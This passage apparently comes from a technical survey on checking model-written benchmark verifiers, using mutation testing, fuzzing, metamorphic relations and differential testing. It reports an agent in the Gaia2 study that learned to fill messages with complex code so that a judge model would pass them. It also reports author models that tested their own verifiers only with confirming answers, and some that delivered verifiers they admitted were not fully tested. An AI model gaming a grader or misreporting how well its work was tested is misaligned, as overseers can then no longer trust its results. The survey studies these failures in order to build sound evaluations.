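The formula is an approximation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends a model in which each group of prompts has its own pass rate. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated data with several texts by each writer and found that accurate intervals also required adjusting the degrees of freedom, which widens the intervals further when there are few groups.

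A simpler approach is to calculate one score per family and treat those scores as the data. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, did this for 5,180 questions that a program generated from 118 machine-maintenance rules written by experts. The error bars became 3.2 times as wide, and the p-value for the difference between the top two models rose from 0.15 to 0.51, so their ranking is very weak evidence of which is better. The paper puts the effective number of questions at about 130. The wider error bars imply a design effect of about 10, or roughly 500 effective questions, still less than a tenth of the total.

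When two students answer the same items, comparing them depends on how the *difference* between their results clusters. A verifier that rejects everything gives both students zero and adds nothing to the difference, but one that rejects one student's preferred format creates a difference on every item in the family. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculated design effects for neighbouring pairs of models in a ranking, grouping the items by category. The median was 1.88, but one pair had a design effect of 31.5 because a few subjects accounted for most of the gap.

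This kind of error bar doesn't cover a fault that the author model repeats in every family. If all 40 verifiers reject answers with a leading space, the families' scores will be close to each other but too low.

### Testing a ranking when some labels are wrong

BenchMaker is a pipeline in which a language model writes both the questions and the answer key. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, checked 80 of its items by hand and found six faulty, three with wrong labels and three with confusing questions. They also derived a way to test, despite such faults, whether one student is better than another.

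Let K be the share of items with random labels, θ a student's accuracy on the sound items, and p the chance that its answer matches a random label. The expected score is

π = (1 − K)θ + Kp

If p is the same for students A and B, it cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other:

π_A − π_B = (1 − K)(θ_A − θ_B)

The student with the higher expected score is therefore also the better one. With N items, an observed score π has a sampling variance of V = π(1 − π) / N. The test statistic divides the observed gap by its standard error:

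z = (A's observed score − B's observed score) / √(V_A + V_B)

If A is no better than B, a lead large enough to put z above 1.64 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The formula does not include K, so a developer can use it without knowing how many labels are wrong.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that a certain share of noisy labels will not affect the statistical significance of a ranking. This is too strong. Noise of this kind doesn't make false alarms more common, but it does make real differences harder to detect, because the gap still shrinks by the factor 1 − K. Take 1,000 items, students with true accuracies of 70% and 65%, and p = 20%:

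| Share of random labels | Expected scores | Gap | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% and 65% | 5 points | 2.39 |
| 30% | 55% and 51.5% | 3.5 points | 1.57 |

The better student's lead is significant in the first row but not in the second.

The test also assumes that items are independent, but items in the same task family are not. With a design effect of 4, even the z of 2.39 would fall by half, to about 1.2.

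The assumption that p is the same for both students is riskier, because a wrong label from an author model is rarely random. Suppose 7.5% of the labels are wrong, and the author model matches 80% of those wrong labels when it takes its own test, while a rival matches 20%. The author model gains 0.075 × 0.6, or 4.5 points, over the rival. The rival has to be almost five points more accurate on the sound items to tie, and a larger test would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

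## Executable checks that need no answer key

A developer can test a verifier without knowing the right answers. A blank reply should fail, whatever the question. If an answer is valid, the same answer in another permitted format should also pass. A **validity suite** is a fixed set of such checks that a task family must pass before anyone uses it to score a student.

Yin and colleagues audited the verifiers and test answers in VerifierBench with Verifier4Verifier, a suite of six checks. They ran the suite on existing benchmarks, but a developer can run the same checks on a family that an author model has just written.

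### Replay, repeatability and provenance

Yin and colleagues label every test answer as they construct it, before they run any verifier. For example, a correct solution in different formatting gets PASS, and an answer that lacks a required argument gets FAIL. The replay check runs the verifier on every answer and compares its verdict with the label. If the verdict and the label differ, at least one is wrong, and somebody has to read the task to find out which.

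Replay cannot detect an error that the label and the verifier share. For example, the prompt for the 5×5 grid leaves out the rule about moving only right or down. The author model would label 17 valid and 13 invalid, the verifier would return the same verdicts, and the family would pass.

The repeatability check runs the verifier again on the same answer from the same starting state. Any change of verdict counts as a failure, so the check can't detect a verifier that gives the same wrong verdict every time. Rare changes take many runs to find. If a verifier gives the wrong verdict once in 20 runs on average, three runs have only a 14% chance of showing both verdicts, and 27 runs have a 75% chance. Yin and colleagues had 27 runs of the one Terminal-Bench task they removed because its verdicts changed.

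The starting state matters because one answer can leave behind data that changes the verdict on the next. In one case, GPT-6-astra tested its draft verifier on a correct movie recommendation, an incorrect one and an empty answer, and got PASS, PASS and FAIL. The incorrect recommendation passed because the simulated apps still held data from the earlier test. After the model added a reset, the verdicts were PASS, FAIL and FAIL.

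The provenance check ties every recorded verdict to the exact contents of the answer and the version of the verifier, for example by storing a fingerprint of each file. It fails if a file no longer matches its record. It doesn't test whether any verdict is right, but it stops a developer from repairing a verifier and then relying on results from the old version. Yin and colleagues had this problem when they studied the author models' own tests, because they couldn't work out which draft of the verifier each test had run on.

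### Input–label consistency and trivial baselines

Two answers that give the verifier identical input must not have opposite labels, because no verifier could then get both right. Suppose a developer labels one reply of "24" valid because the student worked it out, and another invalid because the student guessed. If the verifier receives only the number, the developer has to change either the labels or the verifier's input. Yin and colleagues scanned all 4,993 answers and found no such conflict. The check misses identical answers that share a wrong label.

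The trivial-baseline check replaces the verifier with each of three useless ones: one that passes everything, one that fails everything, and one that passes only the reference solution. The test answers have to expose all three, but one invalid answer and one valid answer that differs from the reference are enough to do that. A set of test answers can therefore pass the check and still miss almost every subtle fault.

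### Mutation testing

**Mutation testing** makes a small deliberate change to a program and checks whether any test result changes. Programmers have used it since the 1970s to judge test suites. In Verifier4Verifier, the program is the verifier and the tests are the labelled answers. Yin and colleagues remove a required check, replace a condition with automatic acceptance, or alter how the verifier handles test results. After the change, at least one answer must get a different verdict, and a crash doesn't count as one.

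Suppose the test answers for the grid task are 24, 25 and a blank, all for the 4×4 sample. If a mutation makes the verifier accept any number, 25 passes and the developer sees the change. If a mutation makes the solver skip every path that starts to the right, nothing changes, because the solver still returns 24. The developer then knows that the set needs a grid whose optimal path starts to the right, such as the flipped sample. On that grid the altered solver returns 27, so the verifier rejects 24.

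Another check in the verifier can hide a mutation by rejecting the same answer for a different reason. When this happens, Yin and colleagues disable the interfering check in both versions, compare them again, and report these results separately.

They tried 1,410 mutations, between two and 11 per task, and their test answers detected every one in the 222 tasks they kept. Detection was required to keep a task, so this perfect result doesn't show how well an ordinary set of test answers would do. Mutation testing also can't reveal a condition missing from the verifier. If the knights and knaves verifier leaves out Charlie's statement, it has no check of that statement for a mutation to remove.

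The audit removed 45 of the 267 tasks, and 35 of those had the skipped-test fault in Terminal-Bench. The other ten had about five different faults between them.

### Which mutations a check misses

One can also mutate the students' answers and count how many faulty ones the verifier passes. In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) did this for KernelBench, which asks models to write small programs for graphics chips. The official check runs each program on five random inputs and compares the outputs with a reference, allowing a small difference.

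Some mutations have no effect. If someone swaps the two totals inside the minimum in the grid formula, the code changes but no answer does, and no test could detect it. Du and colleagues therefore counted a fault only if they had found a valid input on which the program demonstrably fails. That left 7,384 of the 10,303 faults they had generated. The official check missed 16.9% of these, but the rate depended heavily on the kind of fault:

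| Kind of fault | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A plus sign becomes a minus sign | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Two axes swap places | 14.4% |
| Boundary | The program drops the last few elements | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | One part no longer waits for another | 27.8% |
| Precision | The program adds up numbers with too few digits | 78.6% |

A developer who tried only arithmetic slips would think the check was good.

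Many of the misses are due to the tolerance or the choice of inputs. In one problem, the correct outputs average 0.0000025 and the check allows a difference of 0.01, so a program that returns only zeros passes. The official inputs all lie between 0 and 1, so a program can leave out the step that turns negative numbers into zero and still get every output right. Drawing more inputs from the same range doesn't help, but choosing different ones does. Du and colleagues selected two inputs per problem to expose as many faults as possible, and detected 98.0% of the faults, or 94.8% of those they had not used in the selection.

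Results for checks inside longer tasks are less encouraging. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) describes a pipeline for computer tasks that span several applications. Of its 135 accepted final verifiers, 76 referred only to values computed during the run, so a run could pass if its numbers agreed with one another, even if they were wrong. The pipeline then anchored the verifiers to known correct results. In a test with 17,857 mutations, the outcomes were:

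| What revealed the mutation | Mutations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A verifier | 5,534 | 31% |
| Only a difference from the known correct outcome | 6,394 | 36% |
| Nothing | 5,929 | 33% |

Many mutations in the last row may be harmless, since they didn't change the recorded outcome. The mutations in the middle row are more worrying, because a developer without gold labels would have missed all of them.

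### A blank answer and a known-valid answer

The easiest useful check is to run a blank answer and a known-valid answer through the whole scorer, including the code that extracts the student's answer and the code that turns test output into a score. The blank answer must fail and the valid one must pass. Testing only the verifier function can miss errors elsewhere in the scorer. In Terminal-Bench, for instance, the program that read the test output counted skipped tests as passes.

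Blank answers sometimes pass executable checks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent returning empty responses succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. Some tasks deliberately include impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. The agent should refuse these, and the scorer counted empty responses as refusals. The scorer for such a task should require evidence that the agent recognised the problem.

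Another useful trivial student is one that always gives the same answer. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a harder set of reasoning tasks, He and colleagues found that always giving the most common answer in each task scored 13.1%, compared with 11.2% for the Qwen2.5 model they were about to train. Even if every verdict was right, a score of 11.2% is therefore weak evidence about the model's reasoning.

The known-valid answer catches verifiers that reject everything. Several pipelines for command-line tasks build in one or both of these checks:

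- *TerminalWorld* (2026) requires the reference solution to pass every test, and an untouched system to fail every test. It also runs incomplete versions of the solution, each of which has to fail at least one test.
- *CLI-Universe* (2026) requires the tests to fail before the solution runs and to pass afterwards.
- Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, build the task's environment from scratch, run the reference solution in it and keep the task only if the score is positive. They list typical faults of model-written tests, which include fragile file paths, missing imports and assertions that don't follow from the task.

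A reference solution from the author model can share the verifier's misreading of the task. *CLI-Universe* gives a rough idea of how often generated tests reject a solution written independently. Its pipeline wrote new tests for 89 existing Terminal-Bench tasks, and the official solutions passed on 91% of the sampled tasks. Faults in the official solutions may explain some of the remaining 9%. This check can't be run on a new task family, which has no official solutions.

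### Valid answers in several formats

One valid answer exposes a verifier that rejects everything, but not one that rejects every format except its own. The developer therefore writes the same answer in several ways, adds some wrong answers in similar formats and looks for unexpected verdicts. The grid verifier printed by He and colleagues takes the first whole number that it finds between answer tags, so on the 4×4 sample it behaves as follows:

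| Student's reply | Verdict | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | PASS | Correct |
| 024 | PASS | Harmless |
| 24.0 | FAIL | False rejection, unless the prompt rules out decimals |
| 25, then a correction to 24 in new tags | FAIL | False rejection if the last answer counts |
| 24, then a change of mind to 25 in new tags | PASS | False acceptance if the last answer counts |
| Blank | FAIL | Correct |

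The prompt doesn't say which answer counts when there are several, so the fourth and fifth rows show a gap in the prompt as well as in the code. The developer can fix both with one sentence in the prompt and a matching rule in the verifier.

Answer formats can affect scores considerably. He et al. found that an earlier study had underrated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on BIG-Bench Hard because its scorer looked for fixed phrases such as "So the answer is". When they asked for answer tags instead and made the matching more flexible, the score rose from 62.7% to 70.4%. Some of that rise may be due to the changed prompt rather than the scorer.

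Zhu and colleagues point out that a scorer that searches a longer reply for the right answer has to handle words such as "not", and students that list every possible answer. Replies like these belong in the suite as invalid answers, though a real student may still use a format that nobody thought to include.

### Perturbed solutions and fuzzing

A developer with one valid solution can create many test answers from it by making changes whose effect on the verdict is known. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) test their verifier this way in *Gaia2*. The Gaia2 benchmark has agents carry out requests on a simulated phone, and its verifier compares their actions with a reference sequence. Under its rules, swapping two independent actions leaves a run valid, but replying to the wrong email makes it invalid.

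Froger and colleagues warn that such tests catch only behaviour that somebody anticipated. When they used the verifier to train an agent, the agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code, which led the judge model inside the verifier to pass them. They added a check on message style to stop this. They also tested the verifier on 450 hand-labelled runs, and it agreed with 98% of the labels.

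Zhang and colleagues, who built the Veritas system for generating verifiers, choose the changes by reading the code. For each boundary in a verifier's rules, a model writes one answer that just crosses it and another that stays just inside. One official scorer, for a task about finding active genes, ignored wrong genes in the student's list, so listing too many did not lower the score. The researchers count a fault as confirmed only after running an answer that demonstrates it. This rule matters because models report many faults that aren't there. A second model tried to refute each report, and 83% of the 565 it rejected described intended behaviour or exaggerated the problem.

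**Fuzzing** automatically generates large numbers of unusual or malformed answers. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fuzzed deliberately faulty verifiers for arithmetic, tool calls and short programs. The faulty verifiers passed between 56% and 87% of the wrong answers, while stricter versions passed none. Ray designed the faults and the wrong answers together, so these rates don't show how common such faults are.

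Ray also tried three existing open-source checkers:

| Checker | Wrong answers passed | Valid answers passed | Answers it could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 10 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 90 of 100 |
| A stricter checker based on SymPy | 0 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 76 of 100 |
| jsonschema | 0 of 80 | None in the set | 0 of 80 |

The program in the last row had no false acceptances because it could not read a single answer. Ray therefore recommends reporting how many answers a checker accepts and how many it can read. He also warns that a checker can avoid false acceptances by accepting fewer formats, although the SymPy checker lost no valid answers here. The ten answers that math-verify passed contained the right value but not in the required final format, so whether they were wrong depends on how strict the task is meant to be.

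A fuzzer can also generate faulty inputs. Du and colleagues rebuilt a published fuzzing method for graphics programs and found that it rejected correct programs 107 times. Some of its inputs were so large that ordinary rounding differences exceeded the tolerance. The remedy is to run a known-correct program on each input first and discard any input on which it fails.

### Solve rates that fall with difficulty

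If a generator has a difficulty setting, a model's solve rate should fall as the setting rises. He et al. use a one-sided Wald test for a negative correlation to decide whether the rate really falls from level 1 to level 5. A Wald test divides an estimate by its standard error. A simple version fits a straight line to the five solve rates and tests whether its slope is negative.

Suppose the rates are 90%, 80%, 65%, 55% and 40%. The slope is −12.5 points per level with a standard error of 0.5, so the ratio is −25. With five rates, a ratio below about −2.4 is significant at the 5% level, so the family passes. A verifier that passes everything or fails everything gives a flat line, so its family fails.

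Many other faults don't affect the result. For example, if the solver skips paths that start to the right, and this spoils 45% of the grids at every level, the rates fall to roughly 50%, 44%, 36%, 30% and 22%. The slope and its standard error shrink by the same factor, so their ratio is still −25.

A fault can even help a family pass. If the solver uses a shortcut that works on small grids but fails on large ones, a perfect student's scores will fall as difficulty rises. The test can also remove sound families, because a model that solves every item gets the same score at every level. Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for unexpected patterns in trial runs instead. If models always fail easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on difficult ones, there may be a shortcut.

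### Metamorphic relations

A **metamorphic relation** is a rule for how the answer to an item should change when the item changes. Such a rule may be clear even if nobody knows the answer. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) describes how testers use these relations to check software without labelled examples. They run the program on an input and a changed version of it, then check whether the two outputs fit the relation.

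In the grid task, a path that moves only right or down across an n×n grid makes n − 1 moves in each direction, so it covers 2n − 1 cells, including the starting cell. Adding 1 to every cell therefore raises the total of every path by 2n − 1, and the lowest total must rise by the same amount, which is 7 for a 4×4 grid and 9 for a 5×5 grid.

Suppose the prompt states the two-move rule but the solver wrongly searches in all four directions. On the two grids used earlier, the results are:

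| Grid | Solver | Answer | After adding 1 to every cell | Rise | Required rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | Correct | 24 | 31 | 7 | 7 |
| 4×4 | Four directions | 24 | 31 | 7 | 7 |
| 5×5 | Correct | 17 | 26 | 9 | 9 |
| 5×5 | Four directions | 13 | 26 | **13** | 9 |

The 4×4 grid doesn't reveal the fault, because the path with the lowest total needs no moves up or left. On the 5×5 grid, the faulty solver takes a detour through 13 cells, so its answer rises by 13 when the grid is raised. A developer can see that this is wrong without an answer key, but only by comparing answers from the original and raised grids, because both solvers return 26 on the raised grid.

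Since the check needs no labels, it can run on thousands of random grids. Different relations catch different faults:

- Flipping the grid along its diagonal must leave the answer unchanged. This exposes the solver that skips paths starting to the right, whose answer changes from 24 to 27.
- Adding 5 to the starting cell must raise the answer by 5. This exposes a solver that leaves the starting cell out of the total.
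- Doubling every cell must double the answer. This exposes a solver that always returns 1 too much, which adding 1 to every cell does not.

Some faulty programs satisfy several relations at once. A solver that always steps to the smaller neighbour makes the same choices after 1 is added to every cell, so its answer rises from 25 to 32, as required. Swapping the grid's start and end should leave the answer unchanged, and checking this will often expose the shortcut on larger grids. On the 4×4 sample, however, the solver happens to take the same path in reverse and returns 25 again.

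*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applies the method to language tasks, where a change to the input is usually a rewording. It finds that metamorphic testing detects fewer faults than comparing outputs with labelled answers, and that some false alarms are unavoidable. The grid relations avoid false alarms because they can be proved, but the proof depends on the rules of the task. The rise of 2n − 1 assumes that students may move only right or down. If the prompt leaves out this rule but the solver follows it, the relation still holds on every grid and the check misses the mismatch.

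### Who writes the suite

Yin and colleagues also looked at why the author models' own tests missed all the unjustified conditions in the 16 verifiers described earlier.

For eight of the 16, the author model had tested only valid answers that happened to meet the unjustified condition. Yin and colleagues call this confirmatory self-testing. One of the eight is the Django verifier that rejects every change to a file named `__init__.py`. GPT-6-astra tested it with a correct repair in another file, `query.py`, and fixed several technical problems until that repair passed and an incorrect one failed. It never tried a repair in an `__init__.py` file. Testing more repairs in `query.py` would not have exposed the ban, nor would testing more invalid answers, since a verifier is right to reject invalid answers even if its reason is wrong.

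The other eight verifiers never accepted a valid answer during testing. The models acknowledged in their final messages that testing was incomplete but delivered the verifiers anyway. These verifiers then rejected all 72 valid answers that Yin and colleagues gave them.

Successful self-tests are weak evidence even when they include a valid answer. GPT-5.6-sol wrote two verifiers for the task about cancelled bookings, one in each of two harnesses:

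| Harness | Model's own test with a valid answer | Valid answers passed | Invalid answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Passed | 0 of 7 | 20 of 20 |
| Common harness | Could not run | 7 of 7 | 20 of 20 |

The Codex verifier wrongly requires raw text in JSON. It also receives each answer as structured data, and the model's test supplied only the structured data, so the test never reached the faulty condition.

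It seems to help if the author model carries out the task itself. In one task, exchanging a pair of earbuds in a simulated shop, Claude Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code made the exchange, recorded the resulting state and built its verifier around that record. The verifier correctly judged all nine valid answers and all eight invalid ones. In the common harness, the same model could not run its tests locally and wrote down an exchange it had never successfully carried out. That verifier rejected all nine valid answers. This is a single pair of runs, and the harnesses differ in other ways too.

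The usual measures of test quality, whether tests pass and how much code they run, don't reveal tests that merely repeat the code's behavior. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* points out that a test whose wrong expected result matches the faulty code's output passes and also covers that code. A developer who relies on these measures will rate such a test highly.

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) describes a method that hides the code from the model that writes the expected results. It takes the input from an existing test, gives the model only the written description of the task, and asks what the result should be for that input.

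Yin and colleagues propose a more specific remedy, in which the author model traces every condition in its verifier to the instruction, the tool definitions or the rules of the environment. It then tests each condition with one answer that differs in a way the text permits and another that breaks a single requirement. A correct repair in `fields/__init__.py` would have exposed the Django verifier's ban. They also recommend reserving some trials for the final version and treating a test that could not run as inconclusive, not as a failed requirement.

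They did not test whether any of this works. Tracing should have a chance of working on the grid task with the missing rule. The solver considers only paths that enter a cell from above or from the left, and the author model would have to find the sentence in the prompt that justifies this. If it has to quote the sentence word for word, a simple program can confirm that the quotation is in the prompt. A model that assumes the rule might still quote a sentence that doesn't support it, such as the one that asks for a path from top left to bottom right.

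## Second implementations, solvers and proof checkers

A metamorphic relation shows only how an answer should change. To check the answers themselves, a developer can use **differential testing**, which means having the verifier's logic rewritten by another method, running both programs on many items and examining every disagreement. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, describes using it on compilers. He generated test programs automatically, gave each one to several compilers and looked for differences in their results. The method suits verifiers without gold labels because it doesn't require knowing the right result in advance.

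### A slow search against a fast solver

For the grid question, the obvious second method is to list every path and add up its cells. This is slow, but the program is so simple that it offers few chances for a mistake. The number of paths grows quickly with the size of the grid:

| Grid | Paths |
|---|---|
| 4×4 | 20 |
| 7×7 | 924 |
| 10×10 | 48,620 |
| 20×20 | about 35 billion |

Grids in the RESYN family are at most 7×7, so the slow search can check thousands of them at every difficulty level. If the solver that skips paths starting to the right is wrong on 45% of random grids, the chance that it agrees with the slow search on all of ten random grids is 0.3%.

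Rarer faults need more grids. If the programs disagree on a share d of all grids, the probability that N random grids show no disagreement is (1 − d)ᴺ, which is 5% when d is about 3/N. After 3,000 grids without a difference, a developer can therefore be 95% confident that the programs disagree on fewer than one grid in 1,000. This limit applies only to the kinds of grid that the developer drew, and it doesn't cover errors that both programs make.

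When two outputs differ, McKeeman recommends first reducing the input to the shortest one that still shows the difference. A disagreement on a 7×7 grid might shrink to this:

| | |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 |

The path that goes right and then down totals 3, and the path that goes down and then right totals 11. If the fast solver returns 11, the fault is easy to see.

When the two programs disagree, sometimes the slow one is wrong, and sometimes both answers are defensible. McKeeman warns that two correct compilers can differ because the language standard leaves some choices open. He considered such differences false alarms, but they are useful to find in a task family, because the prompt then allows two answers and the verifier accepts only one.

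### What carries over to large grids

The solver applies the same formula at every size, so a wrong index usually causes errors on small grids as well as large ones. But small grids can miss faults that depend on size. Suppose the solver starts every cell's lowest total at 99, as a stand-in for infinity, and replaces it whenever it finds a smaller total. On a 6×6 grid a path crosses 11 cells and its total is at most 99, so this solver is right on every grid up to that size. On a 50×50 grid every path crosses 99 cells and totals at least 99, so the solver always returns 99.

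No number of small grids would expose this. A program may also run out of memory on large items or switch to an approximation. The developer therefore needs some large items whose answers are known by other means. For instance, if every cell of a 50×50 grid contains 2, the lowest total is 198. The developer can also compare the solver with a fast, standard shortest-path algorithm, although two fast programs are more likely to share a mistake than a fast one and an exhaustive one.

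### HardTests: expected outputs from people's programs

Researchers have tried both approaches on programming contests, where official judges supply trusted verdicts for comparison. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) introduces HardTests, a set of tests for 26,600 contest problems. GPT-4o writes programs that generate most of the test inputs, but the expected outputs come from up to eight solutions written by people. The pipeline accepts these outputs if two of the solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

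A new task family has no such solutions. In a smaller experiment on 165 problems, He, Choi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write an exhaustive solution to supply the expected outputs. The resulting tests accepted 17.7% of wrong programs and rejected 2.2% of correct ones. Tests from an existing method, in which the model writes the outputs directly, accepted 32.5% and rejected 2.6%. One of the 11 tests in each suite uses the largest allowed input, which is too big for the exhaustive solution. That test therefore has no expected output, and a program passes it by printing anything before the time limit.

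An exhaustive solution can be correct even when the model's direct attempt fails. One problem asks whether two rows of cards can be rearranged to match, where each card shows a letter or a wildcard that can become any of seven letters. Claude couldn't solve this efficiently, but it wrote a program that tries every replacement. The program is impractical beyond about ten letters, but all its outputs on the small tests were correct.

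### AutoCode: two solutions from the same model

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCode*, have a model write everything needed to judge a contest problem:

- The **validator** rejects inputs that break the problem's rules. The model writes three candidates, plus 10 valid inputs and 30 that only just break a rule, and the pipeline keeps the candidate that sorts the most inputs correctly.
- The **generator** lists all very small inputs, draws random and extreme ones, and builds inputs that make inefficient programs run out of time.
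- The **checker** compares a submitted program's output with the reference solution's, allowing for problems with several correct outputs. The pipeline selects it in the same way as the validator.
- The **interactor** handles problems in which the program asks questions, such as guessing a hidden number. The pipeline keeps the candidate that accepts the reference solution and rejects the most deliberately altered copies of it.

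The model also labels the 40 inputs that decide between the validators, so those labels can share a misreading with all three candidates.

The abstract of *AutoCode*, which appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, sets nearly 99% agreement with official judgments against less than 81% for earlier methods such as HardTests. These figures come from different problems:

| Problems | Tests | Agreement with official judgments | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
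|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,538 from existing datasets | HardTests | 81.0% | 12.1% | 25.8% |
| The same 7,538 | AutoCode | 91.1% | 3.7% | 14.1% |
| 720 recent ones | AutoCode | 98.7% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The fair comparison is 91.1% with 81.0%, which is still a large improvement. Zhou and colleagues couldn't run the earlier methods on the 720 recent problems. For those problems, they also used a newer model, GPT-5 instead of o3, and judged programs written by models instead of by people, so the table doesn't show why agreement was higher.

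The experiment on new problems is closer to what an author model does. The model changes some conditions of an existing problem, then writes an efficient reference solution and a slow exhaustive one. The pipeline keeps the problem only if the two solutions agree on every test that the slow one can finish. This filter removed 27% of the problems and raised the share of correct reference solutions from 86% to 94%.

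If those percentages describe the same set, they imply roughly the following for every 1,000 problems:

| | Reference solution right | Reference solution wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 686 | 44 |
| Removed | 174 | 96 |

The cross-check rejects about two thirds of the wrong solutions, but also a fifth of the right ones. The remaining error rate of 6% is low enough for many uses, but each of the 44 wrong solutions that remain would spoil a whole task family if it were used as the verifier.

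Expert contestants judged 61.6% of the problems good enough for training models and 3.2% good enough for the top international contests. Over 80% of the problems that survived the cross-check were good enough for training. About 4.2% of the problems were solvable, but not by the model that wrote them. Zhou and colleagues note that the cross-check discards these problems, although they are the ones a developer would most like to keep for testing stronger students.

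### Programs that fail together

If two programs are each wrong on 1% of items and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only one item in 10,000. Knight and Leveson tested whether such errors are independent in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Some engineers had argued that testers could write critical software twice and treat an output as correct whenever the two versions agreed.

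Twenty-seven students at two universities each separately wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which program i fails. If failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on an input is

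P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

If P₀ is the chance that no program fails on an input and P₁ is the chance that exactly one fails, the chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that two or more programs should have failed on 127 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

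About half the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student handled only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson attribute this mistake to gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry, not to the specification.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, of which 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests:

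| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs with no failures | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |

Most of the shared failures come from one mistake in geometry. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. For example, a circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. Many programs used the circle through all three points, so they would report that these points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models. The programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the first 200 tests had no failures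 on the million inputs.

Ron and colleagues also had the programs vote in groups of three, which reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. They call this strong evidence that the approach is useful, but much of the gain comes from outvoting the worst program, which alone accounts for 218 of the 387. Voting doesn't help when two of the three programs contain the circle mistake.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the same effect on 224 contest problems with 12 models. They compared the reliability gained by voting with the gain that independent failures would have given. For groups of three programs:

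| What varied | Share of the possible gain when all three had the same | Share when they differed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

A developer who wants a second program should therefore change the model first. Asking the same model to be unconventional, one of the prompt styles, achieves little. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary cases. The percentages may not hold for a frontier author model on a simple task, because most of the models were small or older and Nogueira and colleagues left out problems that nearly all or almost none of the programs solved.

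These studies count an input as a shared failure even if the programs fail in different ways, but differential testing misses a fault only when both programs return the *same* wrong answer. Wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, while unrelated errors in a grid solver will rarely give the same total. Even a common misconception can produce different outputs. For one contest problem, Nogueira and colleagues found 16 patterns of failure among 34 faulty programs, most of which had the same underlying mistake. It therefore helps to compare as much output as possible, such as the lowest total for every cell of the grid instead of only the last one.

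### Writing the second program from the prompt alone

Whoever writes the second program should see only the student's prompt. In the faulty 5×5 family, whose prompt omits the two-move rule, a model that reads only the prompt may write a search that moves in all four directions. The search returns 13, the verifier returns 17, and the disagreement exposes the missing rule. A model that also reads the verifier will probably copy the rule from its code, and then even agreement on a million grids would show only that the model copied the verifier accurately.

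Some testing tools copy a program's behaviour on purpose. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* points out that older generators such as EvoSuite record the program's current behaviour as the expected result. This helps detect later changes, but it assumes that the current code is correct.

Withholding the source code seems to keep a model closer to the written requirements. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma (2026) had models derive expected results for real software bugs from the requirements, without seeing the code. These expected results agreed more with the requirements than with the program under test, although accuracy varied widely between bugs and between models.

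Showing code to the model does less harm when the model only chooses the test inputs. He, Choi and colleagues show it a correct solution at that stage because it then produces valid inputs more often. They still get the expected outputs by running programs written by people.

The prompt-only method can fail if the second model also knows the textbook version of the grid problem, because it may assume the two-move rule without reading it in the prompt. Using a different model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since both models have probably seen the same textbooks.

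### Solvers, planners and theorem provers

For some tasks, an established solver can replace a second program. A constraint solver takes a list of conditions and either finds values that meet them all or proves that none exist. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, such as Microsoft's Z3, does the same for conditions that mix logic with arithmetic and other kinds of data.

In the knights and knaves puzzle, let A, B and C be true if Alice, Bob and Charlie are knights. The three statements become:

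A = not B

B = (A = C)

C = A

The solver finds that only Bob is a knight. The developer adds a condition that rules out this solution and runs the solver again. The second run finds no solution, which proves that the answer is unique. If the author model had left out Charlie's statement, the second run would have found another solution, with Alice as the only knight. When the prompt specifies a single answer, a second solution is a clear sign that a condition is missing.

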